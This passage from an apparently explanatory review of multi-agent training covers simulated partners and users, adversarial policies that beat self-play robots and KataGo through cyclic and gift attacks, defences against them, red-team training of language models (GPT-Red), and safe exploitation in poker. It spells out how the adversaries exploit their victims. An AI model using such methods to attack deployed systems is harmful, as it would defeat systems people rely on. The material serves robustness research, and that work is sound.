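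The new agents, both named Diplodocus, were trained by self-play, with each player's λ drawn at random. Diplodocus-Low trained with values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. In real games, the agent assumed that the other players could be anywhere from human-like to reward-seeking, but chose its own moves with a λ of 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it used 0.01 to stay closer to human openings.

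Bakhtin and colleagues compared these agents with DORA and with BRBot, which trained in the same way but only with pure clones. The first column of results comes from games among programs. The second comes from a tournament in which each agent played 50 games, with six human opponents per game. An average player would score about 14%.

| Agent | Other players in training | Score among programs | Score among people |
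|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Human-like and reward-seeking | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | Human-like and partly reward-seeking | 28% | 27% |
| BRBot | Pure clones | 18% | 23% |
| DORA | Its own copies, no human data | 13% | 13% |

Among programs, the mixed population was clearly better than pure clones. Among people, the standard errors were about 4 points, so the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot could be due to chance. DORA's low score is better evidence that human data helped. But starting from human data wasn't enough. Another agent, which began as a clone and then trained by self-play without the penalty, drifted away from human play and scored only 15% among programs.

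### Partners with human reaction times and perception

Cloning needs recordings of people doing the task. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) instead gives artificial partners some of the limits that psychologists have measured in people. Its task is a version of Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. The agent controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

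Each partner sees the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, and its key presses take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to have an effect. After acting, it needs 120 to 150 milliseconds to recover before acting again. The delays vary from moment to moment and are occasionally much longer, as people's are. The partner also misses changes in speed until they add up to 7% to 11% of the last value it registered, and changes in tilt until they add up to 4.5% to 8%. This follows Weber's law, a rule of thumb about human perception.

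Simmons and colleagues drew 45 different sets of limits and trained one partner from scratch under each. All the partners tried to land well, so their mistakes came from their limits rather than from a different goal or too little training.

In a pilot, 20 people from the researchers' department and their colleagues played the game alone. The constrained partners resembled them more than unconstrained agents did on 15 of 22 features. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, the constrained partners 1.62 times and unconstrained agents 6.12 times. On an overall measure of distance, though, the constrained partners were still about 3.5 times as far from the people as two random halves of the human group were from each other. The constrained partners also left the controls alone less often than people did.

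For the main test, Simmons and colleagues trained agents with four kinds of partner and then paired them with new partners of every kind. This is called cross-play. In the table, a higher score means better landings:

| Partners in training | Score with new partners of the same kind | Score with the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like limits | 203 | 267 |
| Population-based training | 278 | 243 |
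| Fictitious Co-Play | 280 | 233 |
| One partner that learns alongside the agent | 243 | 223 |

Only the agents trained with constrained partners did better with the other kinds. This is weaker evidence for their training than it seems, because constrained partners were the hardest for every agent to work with, so switching partners made the task easier for these agents and harder for the rest. When Simmons and colleagues compared agents on kinds of partner that neither had trained with, training with constrained partners was about as good as population-based training and Fictitious Co-Play. Practising with slow, inattentive partners therefore did not measurably harm teamwork with capable ones.

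All the partners in cross-play were artificial. Simmons and colleagues had planned a study with 100 people but had not yet run it, so whether these partners prepare an agent for people remains untested.

### How closely simulated users match people

Developers of language-model assistants face a similar problem. Practice with real people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the user, usually an ordinary chat model told to act like a customer. It has learned to be helpful and clear, which many customers are not.

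Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the difference on τ-bench, a set of airline and shop enquiries that an assistant must resolve by looking up and changing records. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks, then had 31 language models play the same customers. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and seldom blamed the assistant when something went wrong.

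However, simulated users make some tasks harder and others easier. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested 18 of the shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks where the assistant had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 31% of the American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39% of the time with the American participants.

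The average gap between simulated and real success rates also varied between groups, from 11.7 percentage points for white speakers of Standard American English to 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Switching only the model that played the user changed the assistant's success rate by up to 9 points.

### Simulated users who are difficult on purpose

An obvious remedy is to make simulated users less cooperative. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) built four types of difficult user. One asks for services the assistant can't provide. Another goes off topic and complains if the assistant ignores this. The third gets angry after delays or failures, and the last sends very short or unfinished messages. All of them eventually give every detail the task requires, so the assistant can't fail for lack of information.

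Off-topic users lowered the success rates of all five assistants tested. For example, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's success rate on travel and restaurant bookings fell from 63% to 49%. Angry users made the assistants apologise much more, which used up some of the limited steps the assistants had to finish the task.

Shim and colleagues then trained a small model on conversations with either cooperative users only or an equal mix of the four difficult types. Average success across all five types was 79% after training with cooperative users and 87% after training with difficult ones. The model trained with difficult users also did no worse with cooperative ones, succeeding 94% of the time compared with 92% for the other model. But the training and test users came from the same simulator, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would do with real customers.

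Simulated users can be difficult without being realistic. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) finds that simulated speakers contradict themselves, misunderstand or fail to cooperate at rates that often differ from people's. The simulated users in *ChatChecker* (2025), a system for provoking breakdowns in chatbots, used a more varied vocabulary than people did.

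Better prompts may not be enough to fix this. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to reflect the differences they had found. Some features moved closer to human behaviour, but overall similarity fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100 in a small test on 50 tasks. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study, RealUserSim, found that models exaggerate traits they are prompted to show.

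### Training assistants on real users' messages

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the fourth view for assistants in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of the same small assistant by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. All but one of the simulators were the same chat model with different instructions. The last was that model after further training on messages from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, which made it a clone of chatbot users.

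They compared each trained assistant with the original on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real tasks. They also asked 283 people to write something with two anonymous assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. The table shows how often the trained assistant beat the original, with ties counted as half:

| Simulated user in training | WildBench | People |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model told to act like a user | 55% | 51% |
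| Chat model, after a real user's first message | 60% | Not tested |
| Chat model with a personality, such as impatience | 61% | Not tested |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 68% | 58% |

In the study with people, the margin of error was about 4 points, so practice with the standard role-playing model made no detectable difference. Practice with the model of real users clearly helped. Telling the role-playing model to be impatient or otherwise difficult closed only part of the gap on WildBench. WildBench may slightly favour the model of real users because the benchmark's tasks also come from WildChat, but the study with people doesn't have this problem.

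As in Overcooked, the clone may have helped because it was more varied rather than because it was more human. But Suh and colleagues' results with larger simulators give some reason to think realism mattered. A larger role-playing model didn't produce a significantly better assistant, while a larger clone raised the assistant's win rate on WildBench from 68% to 75%. The larger clone also better predicted what real users wrote.

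The benefit probably depends on the task. The participants wrote blog posts, stories and personal statements, tasks in which a good result depends on learning what the user wants. On WildBench, the clone-trained assistant was not clearly better at maths or coding than the one trained with the standard role-playing model.

Phan and colleagues trained a user simulator on human conversations, some of which included users' notes on why they had sent each message. They then rewarded it for 13 difficult behaviours found in that data, such as changing the requirements midway or not answering a clarifying question. Agents trained with this simulator did better with all nine unfamiliar simulated users than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, averaging 29.5 points against 26.1. The gain may not carry over to real users, because the test users were all simulated.

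### Costs, gaps and blind spots

The first objection to the fourth view is that human data are expensive. Carroll and colleagues needed new recordings and a new clone for every kitchen, whereas Fictitious Co-Play, a method later compared with training on clones, needs none. Supporters can reply that a dozen or so games were enough for a useful clone, and that many services already store conversations, though a new product or game has no past users to copy. Partners with human limits need no recordings of the task at all.

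More seriously, clones are unreliable outside their data, because they learn only from situations that the recorded people reached. As the agent improves, it leads the clone into new situations, where the clone may do things no person would, and the agent can learn to rely on that behavior. Carroll and colleagues saw a version of this with an agent that planned its moves around one of two clones. The agent got stuck in loops when they paired it with the other clone, although both clones came from the same set of games.

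The same problem appears with simulated users. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) introduced UserLM-8b, a model trained on users' messages in WildChat. Its conversations were more varied and harder for assistants than those of GPT-4o playing the user. But when Zhou and colleagues gave it the role of a τ-bench customer, it scored 62 out of 100 for similarity to people, below GPT-4o's 71, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. They attributed this to trouble following complex instructions. Training a model to imitate people in chats is evidently not enough to make it behave like people in other settings.

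To keep the model up to date, Carroll and colleagues suggest periodically recording people interacting with the current agent and retraining the clone. Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulated conversations partway through real ones and keeping them short, so the simulator has less time to drift. The Diplomacy penalty addresses a different weakness. It removes serious blunders but still relies on the clone to reproduce human habits.

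An agent can also be unprepared for behavior that its simulator doesn't capture. People learn during a game of Overcooked, and some learned to keep out of the way of an inflexible self-play agent. The clones never adapted, so an agent trained with them couldn't learn that people do. Carroll and colleagues think this may be why its lead over the self-play agent was smaller with people than in simulation. Similarly, the simulated users that Seshadri and colleagues tested represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English worst, so an assistant trained with them would probably be least prepared for those speakers.

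Carroll and colleagues respond by training with several models of people at once. They argue that no single model has to be accurate, as long as the models together cover the range of human behaviour. This is a sensible reply, but it brings the fourth view close to the third, because the aim is again to cover many ways of playing, with human data as a guide to which ones matter.

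## Does meeting one strange opponent protect an agent from the next?

Supporters of the second and third views both want agents to meet opponents that beat them in unusual ways, but they disagree about how many such opponents an agent needs. If learning to beat one exploiter also makes an agent harder for the next one to exploit, a league with a few exploiters should gradually run out of weaknesses to find. If the agent learns only to counter the trick it has met, the population has to cover nearly the full range of tricks. Researchers have tested this in competitive games by attacking an agent, training it against the attacker and attacking it again.

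### Robots that win by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked the simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play against random past versions of their opponents. The robots played four games. In one, a runner has to reach a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. In another, one robot takes a penalty kick and the other keeps goal. The other two were the humanoid and ant wrestling matches, called sumo.

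For each attack, the researchers froze the victim and trained a new opponent from scratch with PPO. The opponent could react to the victim's movements but had no access to the victim's network, and it was rewarded only for winning. It trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victims' training, and this took about eight hours on four processor cores.

The adversary in the blocking game was the robot mentioned earlier that curls up on the ground. The runner fell over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. The adversarial goalkeeper behaved similarly. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* (2020) describes one penalty in which the goalkeeper drops to the ground and wiggles its legs, and the striker dances sideways, stamps its feet and falls over.

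To find out why this worked, Gleave and colleagues replaced what the runner saw of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. Without a live view of its opponent, the runner beat the adversary in 99% of games but lost to the normal blocker in 78%. The adversary was therefore a very poor blocker, and it won only because the runner's network reacted badly to the sight of its body.

To test whether the runner lost only because it had never seen an opponent on the ground, Gleave and colleagues used one opponent that moved at random and another that didn't move at all. Both won up to half of the penalty kicks, but less than 1% of the blocking and sumo games. In most of the games, unfamiliar behaviour wasn't enough to beat the victims unless the opponent had trained against them. This is evidence against using random players to fix such flaws, because a runner that already beats a random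 blocker more than 99% of the time has almost nothing to learn from playing it.

The attack was weaker in sumo, where a humanoid that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two other victims the adversary won less often than normal opponents did. The adversary also did badly when it controlled an ant body. Gleave and colleagues think this is because an ant has fewer joints for the victim to observe, so the adversary can manipulate less of the victim's input.

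### Training the runner against its adversary

Gleave and colleagues then gave the runner more training. One copy trained only against the adversary. Another met either the adversary or the normal blocker, picked at random for each game. Both copies cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. The first could no longer play against the normal blocker, and the second lost to it 57% of the time, up from 48%.

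When the researchers repeated the attack, new adversaries beat the retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original. Retraining had blocked the first kind of attack, so the new adversaries won by lying flat and tripping the runner up instead. Gleave and colleagues hoped that training against a growing population would work better, but the populations that Czempin and Gleave later tried only delayed successful attacks.

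These robots were much clumsier than people, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. Go programs are a better test because they play far better than any human.

### The cyclic attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. When a player fills the last empty point next to a connected group of the opponent's stones, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

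KataGo is an open-source program that learned Go by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches ahead from the current position. The amount of search is measured in "visits", and a few thousand per move make KataGo much stronger than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary that beats KataGo by capturing a closed loop of KataGo's stones. The adversary places a small group of stones, and KataGo forms the loop by surrounding it. The adversary then surrounds the loop from outside and fills the empty points beside it. KataGo could easily save the loop by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the loop. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and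 this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

The adversary's network started with random weights and trained on games against a frozen KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than copy it. The adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when it searched ahead, so the attacker needed to be able to run KataGo but not to see its weights.

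An untrained adversary that loses every game to a superhuman player would normally learn very little. Wang and colleagues therefore started theirs against an early version of KataGo without search, then moved it on to stronger versions and more search as it started winning. They also trained it to predict details such as who would control each point, so it learned something even from games it lost.

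The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo used a much simpler trick than the cyclic attack. It got KataGo to pass when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules, then passed as well, which ended the game. Training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it discovered the cyclic attack, which the rule did not prevent.

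The cyclic adversary used about 14% as much computation as KataGo had. It also beat KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

The last two figures come from 50 games each. Search helps, but 10 million visits would take more than an hour per move even on good consumer hardware.

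Like agent D in the four-agent example, the adversary is a poor player overall, and it loses even to human amateurs.

Two other superhuman Go programs also have this weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. He won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional unbeatable.

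### Training on examples of the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions with a cyclic attack under way. This worked well against the original adversary. The research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that a KataGo network from May 2023, playing without search, beat it in 94.1% of games. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different cyclic attack.

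Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own, after another year of training that included attack positions. The second alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table shows how often those adversaries won, with the defended program searching at three different levels where results are available:

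| Defended program | New adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Adversary's computation, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic attack | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic attack | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Next adversary in the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
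| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from outside the series | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| New network type | Cyclic attack | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The December 2023 network never lost to the original adversary, but further training, using 8% as much computation as the defence, raised the adversary's win rate to 92%. The adversary won less often when KataGo searched more, as the table shows, but the December network needed only 64 visits to be superhuman. The adversary had also become more specialised, building nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the defence had left fewer weak spots, so the adversary had to target one precisely.

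They also found a different weakness, which they call the gift attack. Go has a rule against repeating an earlier board position. In the gift attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones. It then needs to capture one back, but it can't because that would repeat an earlier position, so an adversary group that had looked dead survives. A human player would not give the stones away. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

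In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which built a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games. Its extra training took 293 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), compared with 1,098 for the previous cyclic adversary. They attributed the difference to luck and a simpler training schedule rather than a weaker defence, but the new positions had clearly not made the next attack impractical to train.

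### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer included only a small share of attack positions in training, to avoid harming the program's ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some strength for robustness. In each of their nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. When KataGo's results stopped improving, they froze it and trained the adversary to beat that version.

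KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each adversary at 256 visits. It also kept beating the earlier ones, probably because games from every round stayed in its training data. Its training therefore did not cycle, as plain self-play can. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, although each adversary was weak enough for an amateur to beat.

After the ninth round, Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that had not played any of the intermediate versions. They started it from an early checkpoint of the original adversary, saved before it had discovered the cyclic attack. The new adversary still found a cyclic attack and, using less than 5% of the defended program's total computation, won 81% of games at 512 visits. After 500 GPU-days it was winning more than 60% at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat an undefended KataGo.

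However, this adversary won only 4% of games when the defended program searched more, at 4,096 visits, and another new adversary won 5%. The original adversary had won 97% against the undefended program at the same number of visits. The defense therefore protected against some new opponents, though the next adversary in the series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The defended program was also slightly weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the original KataGo.

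Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, while training the defended program took only 282. From the fifth round on, Tseng and colleagues no longer had enough compute to train adversaries against high levels of search, and three of the last five adversaries did badly against the programs they were meant to beat. The final adversary beat every version of the defended program, so those three had probably missed remaining weaknesses. Exploiters in TStarBot-X's league fell behind in the same way. Tseng and colleagues doubt that the program learns much from training against such weak adversaries.

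### A different type of network

KataGo used a convolutional neural network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge a group's safety from local clues, and that this might fail for large groups. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so if convolution caused the problem, a transformer should be much harder to beat with a ring.

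Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based Go program by self-play until it was roughly as strong as the best human players, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary beat the program in 2.5% of games at 512 visits without extra training, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. The program misjudged a ring even on an 11-by-11 board, where it is easier to take in the whole position.

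The adversary in this attack used more than four times as much computation in total as the transformer, though most of that had gone into training the original adversary against KataGo. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what causes the weakness than of how much computation is needed to exploit it. A convolutional program that Tseng and colleagues trained in the same way became vulnerable at a lower level of play, so transformers may be slightly more robust. Both programs became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they got stronger.

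KataGo released its first official version with transformers in July 2026 and began using them for self-play in August. The new networks are stronger and more efficient than its earlier ones, whereas Tseng and colleagues' transformer was weaker than comparable convolutional networks. The published win rates only go up to May 2024, so they don't measure how robust the new networks are. Tseng and colleagues left open whether a much deeper transformer would resist cyclic attacks, and greater strength is not a good reason to expect that it would.

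### Why the defences did not generalise

A person can beat the cyclic attacks with one rule, which is to capture the small group inside the ring before losing the ring. Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur could do this almost every time, whichever adversary set up the position. The defended programs learned a much narrower defense, and adversaries could still beat them by making small changes to the ring or the group inside it.

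KataGo's developer offered an explanation in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the research team's summary of the work. Fights over rings can differ in many ways, such as ring size, how many empty points each group has left, and whether the group inside could survive on its own. These combine into an enormous number of situations. Ordinary fights in Go are just as varied, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn. Rings are too rare in self-play, and what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough. An adversary learns to exploit one or two of the resulting flaws and gains nothing by finding the others.

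The nine-round experiment helps show whether an agent remains vulnerable because its training examples are too rare or too similar. Cyclic adversaries were the opponents in 18% of training games, so rings can't have been rare, yet the defended program still lost to new versions of the attack. More examples are therefore not enough if they all come from a handful of adversaries, each of which tends to form its own shape. This result fits the developer's explanation, which implies that nine adversaries would expose only a few of the flaws.

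Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. An agent that always faces an equally strong opponent that chooses moves in the same way may have little reason to explore. It can then settle on a way of judging groups that works in almost every game it plays but fails badly on rings. This explanation is plausible and fits the finding that more self-play made their programs stronger without making them safer. But they reached it partly by ruling out convolution as the cause, and they didn't train an equally strong program without self-play for comparison.

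The gift attack probably has a different cause. According to KataGo's developer, the shape it uses is fairly common and almost always harmless. The network's predictions in these positions don't change when the repetition rule does, so the network seems to have learned that the shape is safe and missed the rare case where the rule matters. The mistake plays out within two or three moves, which is why more search corrects it more easily than the mistakes a cyclic attack exploits. More practice with rings would not help here, which is a problem for any plan to make an agent robust by studying one type of attack in depth.

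Tseng and colleagues conclude that defences need to generalise better and training needs to be more diverse. Since defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, they think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. Building one would require faster ways to find varied attacks, because the search for attacks used most of the computation in their nine rounds. They also suggest population methods such as PSRO, which might discover cyclic attacks without outside help. But PSRO did badly on much smaller board games in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison, so it is uncertain whether it would find these attacks in Go.

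Searching directly for situations in which an agent does badly takes less compute than training adversaries to find its weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID, which finds many different situations of this kind without training an adversary. This addresses the main limitation of the Go adversaries, each of which settled on one way to win. But someone would still have to show that training on the failures MADRID finds protects an agent from other failures.

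### What a weak opponent can teach

The Go and robot experiments support part of the case for weak opponents. An opponent that loses to amateurs can reveal a flaw that remains after millions of games against strong copies of the agent, and a few months of training on examples can fix that version of the flaw. Fixing it is worthwhile even if new versions remain, because people can copy a known attack without training their own adversary. Players have used the cyclic attack against several other Go programs.

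But the useful opponents, though weak, had each trained for a long time against their victim. Wang and colleagues also tried several simple scripted strategies, which exposed much less. One won almost half of its games as White against KataGo without the rule about passing. None worked well once the rule was added, even though KataGo still had the cyclic weakness.

Training against random disturbances also prepares an agent poorly for a targeted attack. In the small games of *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an attacker learns which of a player's actions to remove. Training the player with random sets of actions removed didn't help against this attacker, and a simpler method that dropped actions at random reduced the damage by only about a quarter. The study suggests that a defence should protect the player in the situations where losing an action does the most harm.

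Continued training against learned attackers may work better for language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that this training steadily improved the models' results on held-out attacks, although some of the attackers came to use only a narrow class of strategies.

For Go, the evidence favours the third view on how much variety an agent needs and the second on where to find it. KataGo did not learn the general rule from a few exploiters, but it would probably have learned even less about rings from random or merely bad players. A designer who finds one exploiter should treat it as one of a family of attacks and generate as many different members of that family as possible. The designer must then test the defended agent against a newly trained adversary, because every defence in these experiments looked successful against the old one.

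## Does training against weak opponents make an agent easier to exploit?

The robot runner that trained only against its adversary learned to beat it but could no longer play against a normal blocker. Training against weak players carries a similar risk. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent has to give up uniform random play to do better than break even against someone who always plays rock. Playing paper every time wins the most, but it loses every game to anyone who plays scissors. Weak opponents therefore reward an agent for moving away from safe play. How far it moves depends on how often it meets them, who its other opponents are, and whether it can tell its opponents apart.

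### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a compromise between safe play and a best response. They imagine an opponent that has to follow a fixed weak policy with probability w and is otherwise free to do whatever hurts the agent most. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as a coin flip before the game, whose result only the opponent sees. The restricted Nash response is the policy π that maximises

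w u(π, σ_weak) + (1 − w) min u(π, σ)

where u is the agent's average payoff, σ_weak is the fixed weak policy, and the minimum is over every policy σ that the free opponent could play. When w is 0, this is ordinary equilibrium play. When w is 1, it is a best response to the weak policy. In training terms, w is the share of games against the weak player, and an ideal exploiter plays the rest.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling proved that no policy that is at least as hard to exploit as π wins more from the weak player. If one did, it would do at least as well as π against the free opponent, because its worst possible result would be no worse than π's. It would also do better against the weak player, so its total would be higher than π's. That is impossible, because π has the highest total.

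### An always-rock bot

In rock-paper-scissors against a bot that always plays rock, the restricted Nash response changes abruptly at two values of w:

| Share of games against the bot | Agent's rock/paper/scissors | Winnings per game from the bot | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Above 2/3 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

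A small share of games against the bot is harmless because the free opponent adjusts its play to offset the bot's. If the bot always plays rock and plays 20% of the games, the free opponent plays rock in only a sixth of its own games and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors. The agent then meets each choice in a third of all its games, so it gains nothing by favouring paper.

When the bot plays more than a third of the games, the agent faces rock more than a third of the time, even if the free opponent never chooses it. The agent therefore replaces scissors with paper, but still plays rock a third of the time to protect against the free opponent's scissors. When the bot plays more than two thirds of the games, the free opponent plays so few that the agent does better by always playing paper.

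The first gains against the bot add the least exploitability. Moving from uniform play to the middle policy raises the agent's winnings from the bot by 0.67 and its exploitability by 0.33. Moving from there to pure paper raises its winnings by only another 0.33 and its exploitability by another 0.67.

Other games have different thresholds, so no share of weak opponents is safe in every game. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that in this game, every gain from trusting a correct belief about the opponent comes with an equal loss when the belief is wrong. Against a bot that always plays heads, random play remains optimal until the bot is the opponent in half the games, and then the agent switches to heads all at once.

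### When the other opponents are copies

The free opponent in these calculations never plays the bot, so its only incentive is to beat the agent. In self-play, the other opponents are copies of the agent that have also learned to exploit the bot, which makes even a small share of weak opponents harmful in rock-paper-scissors.

Suppose the agent plays 20% of its games against the bot and 80% against its current copy, and training settles where no change would improve its score. Now the copies have to make up for the extra rock, so the agent itself plays rock only a sixth of the time. It wins nothing on average from the bot, because it plays paper and scissors equally often. But a new opponent who always plays scissors wins 0.25 a game from it. The same calculation for other shares gives:

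| Share of games against the bot | Exploitability if a free opponent plays the rest | Exploitability if copies play the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 1 |

A designer who adds weak players to self-play should also include exploiters that train only against the main agent, as AlphaStar's main exploiters did. AlphaStar's rule for choosing opponents also gave few games to players that the agent already beat, which limits the harm from weak players but gives the agent little chance to learn how to exploit them.

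### Restricted responses in poker

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling tested their method in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They modelled seven poker programs and computed a best response to each, using a simplified version of the game. To build the models, they watched each program play up to 5 million hands against a player that called or raised at random. This worked better than watching it play against itself or against a near-equilibrium program, because random play led to a wider range of situations. The random player was useful for learning how a program behaves, but no agent was trained against it.

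The best responses won heavily from the programs they targeted but did badly against others, so an agent that specialises in one weak player can evidently lose to another. One of the seven programs, A60, was so weak that the best response to it won 2.17 small bets per hand, nearly three times what a player who always folds would lose. Yet the best responses to the other six programs all lost to A60.

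The researchers then computed restricted Nash responses, choosing w for each program so that exploitability in the simplified game was about 100. The table compares four of them with the best responses. The averages are over all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program:

| Program modelled | Best response: winnings from it | Best response: average | Restricted response: winnings from it | Restricted response: average |
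|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

The near-equilibrium program averaged 56 and won only 93 from A60. The restricted responses therefore kept a useful part of the winnings and avoided the heavy losses, but all seven lost to the near-equilibrium program, by between 11 and 45.

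Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, measured the effect of w in Leduc poker, where they could compute exploitability exactly. They used a variant in which the opponent is partly restricted at every decision, instead of for a whole hand at a time. The agents built their models of six opponents from the hands they played:

| Weight on the weak model | Average gain over equilibrium play, chips per hand | Highest exploitability |
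|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.122 | 0.062 |
| 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.143 |
| 0.7 | 0.235 | 0.248 |

For comparison, the most exploitable policy in this game loses about 6 chips per hand. Exploitability rose gradually, without the sudden jumps of rock-paper-scissors.

The way the agent combined the two goals mattered more than the weight. Li and Huang also tried an agent that flipped a coin before each hand to choose between equilibrium play and a best response to the same kind of model. In their main test, its exploitability reached 2.04, compared with 0.143 for a restricted response with a weight of 0.5, and its average gain was only slightly higher. The coin-flipping agent was more exploitable because it had no protection in the half of its hands where it played a best response, whereas a restricted response provides protection in every hand.

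These figures come from solving the game against a free opponent that responds almost perfectly. A learned exploiter responds less well, so the same share of weak players could do more harm in an ordinary training population.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted Nash response takes the same risk in every game. In a long match, an agent can instead adjust its risk based on how the opponent has played so far. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed how to do this without the agent's expected total ever falling below the value of the game.

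One method keeps a running total of what the opponent has given away through mistakes, which *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) calls gifts. In each round, the agent considers only policies whose exploitability is no higher than this total, and plays the one that does best against its model of the opponent. The total rises when the opponent makes more mistakes and falls if the opponent turns out to be setting a trap, but it never drops below zero.

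The total has to count expected winnings because actual winnings include luck. A player choosing uniformly at random may play paper against rock and win a point, but the opponent gave up no expected value by playing rock. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every choice breaks even on average against uniform play. An agent that accepts no risk can therefore never start exploiting the always-rock bot.

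Suppose players can also forfeit a round, which costs them 2 points. If the opponent forfeits once, the agent gains 2 points to risk. It can then play paper for the next two rounds, and even if the opponent plays scissors both times, the agent loses only the 2 points it gained.

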